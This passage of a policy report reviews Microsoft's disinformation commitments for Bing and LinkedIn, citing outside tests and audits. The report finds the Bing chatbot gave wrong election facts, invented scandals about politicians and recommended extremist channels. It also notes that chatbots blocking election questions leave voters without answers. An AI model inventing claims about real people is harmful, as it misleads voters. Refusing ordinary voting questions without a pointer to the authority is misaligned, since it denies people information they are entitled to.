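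In the March 2025 report, Microsoft wrote that it had "continued piloting" the tools in the second half of 2024 and had launched the recording app for Android and Apple phones. It planned no further measures under that commitment for the next six months. Microsoft kept its promise to offer the tool and extended it to Europe, but the tool remained a pilot throughout the election year it was built for. Microsoft's entry on Commitment 20 in the March 2026 report does not mention the tool.

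The other main tool was a web page where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves. In March 2024 Microsoft presented it as a way for candidates to help with "the global detection of deepfakes", but in its letter to Warner the company said the page was only for deepfakes on its own platforms. Ordinary users could report false AI-made claims on its services about how to vote. By March 2025 election authorities could also use the page.

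Either tool is hard to judge without knowing how many people used it. Microsoft's descriptions of them in the March 2024 report, the letter and the March 2025 entry on Commitment 14 do not include the number of campaigns that signed their media, files they signed, deepfakes candidates reported or deepfakes Microsoft removed. Warner had asked directly about the "engagement rate" of Microsoft's public education work, but the reply contains no rate. The closest thing to a usage figure is Microsoft's forecast that it would hold hundreds of training sessions on deceptive AI, with nearly 1,000 participants from political groups on four continents, between the signing of the accord and the US presidential election.

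Microsoft put some of the responsibility on political parties. In *Addressing the deepfake challenge ahead of the European elections* (2024), it called on them not to make or spread misleading AI content, and praised those that had signed a code of conduct for the European vote. It also ran an awareness campaign in all 27 EU countries, with a quiz that asked people to tell real pictures from AI-made ones. The quiz was meant partly to show how hard this is. That difficulty is a good argument for labels, since voters may not be able to tell the difference without them.

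### LinkedIn's writing tools, fake profiles and deepfakes

Unlike Bing users, LinkedIn members can publish generative AI output on the same site where they create it. In its September 2023 report, Microsoft described three LinkedIn features: Collaborative Articles, in which AI drafts articles on professional subjects; Profile Writing Suggestions; and a tool for writing job descriptions with AI, which was then available only in the US.

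LinkedIn released new features gradually and limited how often members could use them, to notice abuse early. For Collaborative Articles, it reviewed the prompts in advance for subject and style. It filtered what members typed and what the AI wrote, and used blocklists to replace harmful terms with neutral ones. Members had to review and edit AI suggestions for their profile before they appeared there, and could use a form to report AI errors, including "hallucinations" (statements the AI had made up). LinkedIn applied the same rules to AI text as to everything else on the site.

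These precautions are sensible for a site where most AI text concerns jobs and careers, but they do less to inform readers. LinkedIn told people that AI had contributed to Collaborative Articles, but its entry mentions no such notice on profiles, where a recruiter might most want one. The entry also contains no figures, such as how much text the filters blocked or how many hallucinations members reported. The March 2024 report repeats the entry almost word for word, including the statement that LinkedIn launched these products "during the reporting period", although LinkedIn answered "No" to the form's question about whether it had introduced anything new.

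LinkedIn published much more about fake accounts, as the table shows. The figures cover the European Economic Area.

| Count | Jan–Jun 2023 | Jul–Dec 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts blocked or restricted | 6,821,792 | 7,465,115 |
| Accounts that connected to or followed them | 470,474 | 418,443 |
| Fake accounts that posted in the feed | Not reported | 132,815 |

The number of fake accounts rose by 9 per cent while the number of accounts they reached fell by 11 per cent, which may mean that LinkedIn was stopping them sooner. Microsoft reported that LinkedIn stopped 99.7 per cent of fake accounts worldwide "proactively" in the first half of 2023. Here "proactively" means before a member reported the account. An account stopped this way could still have reached members, since more than 470,000 European accounts connected to or followed a fake one in the same six months.

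The counts do not separate accounts that used AI from the rest, and LinkedIn cautions that they do not show how many accounts spread falsehoods. LinkedIn has software for finding AI-made faces. In the letter to Warner, Microsoft wrote that it can distinguish real profile photos from those made by several kinds of image generator, including Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, but gave no error rate. When LinkedIn finds a deepfake, it stores a hash of the fake to find further copies, a method that works well when many people repost the same fake but cannot recognise a new one. LinkedIn's reviewers also consult fact-checking sites about suspected deepfakes.

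LinkedIn reported no figures on deepfakes in either report covering 2023. Microsoft noted in September 2023 that the signatories' working group had judged three of the Code's four indicators on manipulated media "theoretically fit for purpose" and the fourth optional. LinkedIn said it left the indicators blank because it could not reasonably determine the intent or origin of such content, and because publishing details of how hostile actors work would help them avoid detection.

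The first reason is partly convincing, because the same altered picture can be a joke or a deception. The second is persuasive for details such as whom an operation targeted. Neither explains why LinkedIn could not publish a simple total, such as the number of uploads that matched a known deepfake or the number of AI-made profile photos it detected. Counting these requires no judgement about intent, and an attacker would learn very little from the total. LinkedIn also argued that its real members "do not knowingly post misinformation", because colleagues and employers can see what they write, though Microsoft softened this to "generally do not" in the March 2024 report.

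In March 2024, LinkedIn said it had no plans under Commitment 20 for the next six months, but within about three months Microsoft told Warner that LinkedIn was starting to automatically label images and videos containing C2PA metadata. The labels would appear first in the main feed and later in other places, including adverts. Both human-made and AI-made material can carry the label, so members have to read the details to find out which it is. The metadata must also still be in the file at upload. A picture from Bing Image Creator should therefore get this label if a member posts the original file, but will not if the member posts a screenshot.

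### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act makes part of this voluntary work a legal requirement. Article 50 requires companies that provide systems for generating images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as AI-made. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Those who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work. A similar duty covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

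Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act's timetable in 2026, so the date may be different for tools already on the market by then, such as Bing Image Creator, and is worth confirming in the amended text.

For Bing, the requirement that marking be "robust" may be the hardest part of the marking duty to meet with metadata alone, because a screenshot easily removes it. For LinkedIn, the duty could apply more readily to AI-drafted articles than to profile suggestions, because the Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user wrote. Article 50 places its duties on those who provide and use AI systems, so it does not require a website that only hosts someone else's picture to preserve the marking or show it to viewers.

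## Comparing the reports with outside tests and reviews

Outside reviewers found many gaps in Microsoft's reports under the Code, but the three reviews described below include no separate verdict on Commitment 15 or on the chatbot's safeguards. Tests of the chatbot are better evidence of whether the safeguards worked. In a large test on three elections held in October 2023, 31 per cent of its answers contained factual errors. The European Commission questioned Microsoft about such errors in 2024 and warned of fines, but as of July 2026 its list of enforcement actions showed no formal proceedings against Bing.

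### How reviewers rated the reports

Reviewing a company's report can show whether the company answered the Code's questions, but not whether its chatbot gives voters correct answers. Mündges and Park acknowledge this limit in *But did they really?* (2024). They checked the first reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, 859 pages in all, for missing descriptions and figures under each measure. Two coders worked independently, and the lead authors settled any disagreements. Each measure received a score from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

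Microsoft's average score was 1.9, just behind Meta and TikTok at 2.0 and Google at 2.1. Its descriptions were incomplete for 54 per cent of the measures that required them, and its figures were incomplete for 59 per cent of the measures that required figures. The differences between the four companies are too small to mean much, since the scores depend partly on the coders' judgement.

The reporting form lists 12 manipulative tactics, and Microsoft gave figures for four of them on LinkedIn. Mündges and Park point out that most of the other eight are possible on LinkedIn, and that other companies reported on some of them. They also think LinkedIn's figure for fake followers was too low, because it counted each fake account once even if the account followed many pages. Microsoft mentioned "pilot" fact-checking arrangements with two news agencies but did not say whether they covered the EU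 or what LinkedIn paid.

Mündges and Park scored the part of the Code that contains Commitment 15 but published no separate result for that commitment. They also could not have judged Bing's chatbot, because Microsoft's first report dates from January 2023 and the chatbot launched in February.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, relied more on people who deal with the companies. Cesarini, Ginsborg and colleagues (2024) sent EDMO's national and regional hubs questionnaires about the first half of 2023 for *Platforms’ Implementation of the CoP Commitments on Media Literacy, Research and Fact-checking*. They also used a December 2023 survey by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, an association of more than 50 fact-checking organisations, of its members.

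The respondents ranked Microsoft's media literacy campaigns last among the four companies for quality and reach. But LinkedIn and Meta's services scored above Google's services and TikTok on giving fact-checkers access to information. Cesarini and colleagues describe these results as expert opinions that may not represent the whole field, and warn that regulators could not base enforcement on them alone.

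EDMO's next evaluation, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), was harsher. It examined the reports on the first half of 2024. Two reviewers for each service graded how complete and verifiable its report was, and 91 experts from 25 countries answered a survey on how well the companies' efforts worked. Microsoft received "Low" compliance ratings on all eight commitments examined, the worst result of any company. The experts rated its work "Poor" for users and fact-checkers and "Very poor" for researchers.

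The expert ratings are based on little direct experience of Microsoft. Respondents listed seven tools, activities or agreements involving Bing or LinkedIn, compared with 63 involving Facebook or Instagram, and none of the seven concerned research. The "Very poor" rating therefore probably reflects a lack of cooperation more than bad cooperation. Botan and Meyer also advise readers to consider the particular risks of Microsoft's services, which is reasonable because a search engine has no user posts to label. However, this does not excuse the lack of figures on tools that Microsoft reported offering.

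Both EDMO evaluations cover the same eight commitments on media literacy, tools for recognising disinformation, research and fact-checking, but not Commitments 14, 15 or 20. Botan and Meyer mention AI only in passing, for example when they criticise Microsoft for claiming to detect disinformation with AI without showing how well this works. Their evaluation was partly out of date for Bing when it appeared in June 2025. After the withdrawals that January, Bing subscribed to only parts of two of the eight commitments, according to the table in Microsoft's March 2026 report.

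### Testing Bing Chat on three elections

For *Generative AI and elections* (2023), the non-profit groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Bing Chat about the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse and the Swiss federal election. Academics and journalists helped them write questions that voters might ask, such as who was standing, what the polls showed and how to vote. From 21 August to 2 October 2023, automated browsers with German or Swiss internet addresses put the questions to the chatbot. The groups had prepared 3,515 prompts but could use only 867 because of Bing's barriers against automated use. They repeated these prompts and collected 5,759 answers.

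Thirteen people then classified 1,374 of the answers. They marked an answer as containing a factual error if any of its information was plausible but wrong, or entirely made up. They marked an answer without such an error as evasive if the chatbot refused, changed the subject, challenged the question or warned that the information might be incomplete or change. They counted only the remaining answers as accurate.

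The table shows the results, with percentages calculated from the groups' counts.

| Answers | Number | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| In English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| In German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| In French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| On Bavaria and Hesse | 630 | 46% | 25% | 30% |
| On Switzerland | 744 | 17% | 51% | 31% |

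More than half of the answers concerned Switzerland, which is outside the EU and therefore outside the Code. Including them barely changes the error rate, which was 30 per cent for the two German states alone. But the evasion rate was twice as high for Switzerland as for the German states, so the overall figure of 39 per cent is too high for the German states.

The chatbot did best in English, which is not an official language in any of the three places. Its error rate was lower in French than in German, but it evaded most of the French questions and so had fewer chances to be wrong. It gave fewer accurate answers than wrong ones in French. Microsoft stated that its interventions work in all EU languages, but the answers were not equally reliable across the languages tested.

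The evasion rate covers more than refusals, because correct answers that came with a warning counted as evasive. Wrong answers counted as errors with or without a warning, so the 31 per cent error rate is more reliable. This difference in counting makes the chatbot look somewhat less accurate than it was, so the near-equal numbers of accurate and wrong answers do not mean that half of its direct answers were wrong.

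Many of the errors concerned basic facts. The chatbot often named Volker Bouffier as the lead candidate of the conservative CDU in Hesse, although he had retired from politics more than a year earlier. AlgorithmWatch reported in its interim findings that on 12 September the chatbot gave the Freie Wähler party 4 per cent in Bavaria, when polls put it between 12 and 17 per cent. The chatbot also invented scandals, such as a Swiss member of parliament taking money from a lobby group to promote legalising cannabis products.

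The chatbot made these errors even though its answers were grounded in web pages. Some wrong answers cited the Swiss broadcaster SRF and the government portal ch.ch, although the information on both sites was correct. Such a link can make an error more convincing, because a voter who recognises the source may not open it. One of Bing's main safeguards is to rank reliable sites higher, but this cannot solve the problem if the model summarises their content incorrectly.

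The answers also did not improve as the elections approached. The groups asked the chatbot 13 times in German which candidates were standing in Hesse, and it was right about a fifth of the time. It named outdated candidates on 21 August, gave the correct ones three days later, and named outdated candidates again a week after that. One correct answer was therefore poor evidence that Microsoft had fixed a problem.

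The test has limits too. Usually only one person classified each answer, consulting a second when in doubt. The sample also depended on which prompts got past Bing's barriers and how often the groups repeated them. The questions covered election subjects, so the error rate does not apply to everything people asked Bing Chat. Still, the questions were ordinary, and the answers came from the chatbot's default setting.

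Microsoft's report on the second half of 2023 shows that Bing intervened often, but it includes no error rate to compare with the test's. In the test, many wrong answers about these elections still reached the user.

### Microsoft's reply and a second test

In early October 2023, before publishing its interim findings, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six of the prompts that had produced questionable answers. Microsoft replied that it had already made "significant improvements", corrected some of the examples, and begun basing the chatbot's answers on the top search results. It also recommended the stricter "Precise" setting for sensitive subjects. That advice would not have helped most users, because Bing Chat still started in "Balanced" mode when the groups published their full report in December.

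The groups then checked the corrections by hand. They ran each of the six prompts at least twice more and added 14 that Microsoft had not seen. The results were mixed:

- **Polls.** The chatbot gave the correct figures for Bavaria in two answers.
- **A scandal in Bavaria.** It now correctly described an antisemitic leaflet linked to the politician Hubert Aiwanger, which it had earlier confused with a leaflet about the coronavirus. On a related prompt that Microsoft had not seen, it declined to discuss him.
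- **Telegram channels.** It had earlier recommended four channels for information on the Swiss election, three of them extremist or with extremist tendencies. It now refused, and did so in English although the question was in German.
- **Corruption allegations.** It made up a story in two out of three attempts.
- **Swiss candidates.** It still matched candidates with the wrong parties and cantons.

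AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics conclude that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling" to fix the problem. The check is too small to show how much the error rate changed, and some answers had clearly improved. But it does support the narrower criticism that Microsoft had corrected some known examples without stopping the same kinds of error elsewhere. The groups also objected that the election measures Microsoft announced in November 2023 dealt with other people's misuse of AI, not its own chatbot's mistakes.

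Microsoft's report on those months includes one planned measure that could help a voter with a sincere question. Bing would show information panels for the 2024 European elections, with a link to official voting information. Such a panel can give the right date even when a chatbot gives the wrong one, but it cannot correct an invented scandal.

AlgorithmWatch returned to the subject in August 2024, before elections in the German states of Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg, and worked with CASM Technology to test Copilot, Google's Gemini and two versions of ChatGPT. Marsh (2024) reports in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* that the team put 512 prompts to the chatbots several times a day for two weeks and analysed 107,021 answers. Marsh found better safeguards in Copilot and every other system except the older version of ChatGPT. Providers said they now blocked election questions,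 gave more accurate answers and cited sources better.

Marsh nevertheless judged the chatbots unsuitable as a source of political information. That verdict covers them as a group, so it doesn't provide a newer error rate for Copilot than the 2023 figure. Microsoft responded much as it had the year before, saying that Copilot relied on highly ranked search results and that the company was monitoring the elections to improve it. The 2023 test had already shown that using well-ranked sources did not prevent errors.

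Blocking election questions would reduce errors, but a voter who asks when polling stations close still needs an answer or a link to the authority that has one. A refusal without such a link is safer than a wrong time but hardly more useful. Testers therefore need to report refusals and errors together, since a company can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions.

### The Commission's requests for information

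The European Commission sent questions about generative AI to eight services under the DSA in March 2024, about three months before the European elections. The services were Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X, according to Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* (2024), an article from the law firm's news service. The companies had until 5 April to answer the questions about elections and 26 April to answer the rest.

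Microsoft's answer left out internal documents and data that the Commission wanted. On 17 May the Commission therefore made a legally binding request, which it announced in *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). The request concerned Copilot in Bing and Image Creator by Designer. The Commission suspected that Bing might have broken the DSA in how it handled the risks of false answers, the viral spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters.

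Microsoft had ten days to reply, until 27 May. The Commission could fine it up to 1 per cent of its total annual income or worldwide turnover if it missed the deadline or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a missed deadline, the Commission could also add periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover. These penalties were for failing to answer properly, not for the suspected breaches. The Commission stressed that a request for information did not determine what it would do next.

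The European Commission's public list of enforcement actions, as updated on 24 July 2026, shows four requests to Bing, three in the first half of 2024 and one in September 2025, but no formal proceedings, preliminary findings or fines. The Commission sent the September 2025 request on the same day as requests to Apple's App Store, Google Search and Booking.com, so that request probably dealt with something other than Bing's AI answers.

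This outcome does not clear Bing, because the list gives no reason for it. The Commission may have been satisfied with the documents, or it may have lost interest once Microsoft moved the chatbot out of Bing in October 2024. The list does show that the Commission is willing to investigate a chatbot under the DSA, since it opened an investigation into X's recommender systems and its chatbot, Grok, in January 2026.

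### Bing's "Low" risk rating and its first audit

Microsoft's own view is more reassuring. Its second and third yearly risk assessments under the DSA rated Bing's remaining disinformation risks as "Low". These ratings describe the risk Microsoft believes is left after its safeguards take effect, so they depend on how well it has measured those safeguards.

Bing's first independent audit found weaknesses in this area. The accountancy firm Deloitte examined the period from 25 August 2023 to 31 May 2024, which includes most of the election test and the Commission's 2024 requests. In the audit report, published by Microsoft (2024), Deloitte's overall conclusion was negative. It reached positive conclusions on 27 of the 35 requirements and negative conclusions on three, and lacked the evidence to judge the other five.

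The overall result can mislead, because Deloitte found that Bing met its duties to assess and reduce risks. One of the three failures concerned the duty to offer users recommendations that do not rely on profiling, which has little to do with false answers. Deloitte's comments on the risk duties are more relevant. It noted that Bing had no formal controls for monitoring its risk assessment, had not formally matched its safeguards to measurable controls, and had no formal system for monitoring the safeguards, including tracking and evaluating metrics. It recommended that Bing correct these weaknesses in January and February 2025.

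Deloitte's approval is also limited in scope. To check the duty to reduce risks, its staff inspected the risk assessment, policies and supporting documents, and checked whether Bing's risk ratings fell once Bing took its safeguards into account. The procedures listed for this duty do not include asking the chatbot questions. Deloitte also gave no opinion on the design or operation of Bing's algorithms, and did not audit the Code's commitments because this was not yet required.

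The audit and the election test are therefore compatible. Bing could have a risk assessment that satisfied the auditor while its chatbot gave wrong answers to about three in ten election questions. The audit also does not show whether the later "Low" ratings are right, because it covers an earlier period. Microsoft may have improved its controls since then, and Bing's AI features have changed.

Microsoft collects some of the figures that would help. Its *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, says that Bing tracks error rates for the classifiers and filters that check searches and prompts, including how often they block too much or too little. The report does not include the results. Microsoft argues in it that Bing's AI features do not generally carry out "content moderation" as the DSA defines it, because users do not supply the content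 that Bing generates.

Microsoft does give one related count, the 1,817 appeals that users of Bing's image and video creators made against decisions such as account suspensions. According to the same report, Bing had about 3.4 million monthly users in Romania and 2.5 million in Ireland in the first half of 2026. Unless use has changed greatly since late 2023, a shortage of Romanian users cannot explain why Bing recorded so few treated impressions in Romania compared with Ireland at that time.
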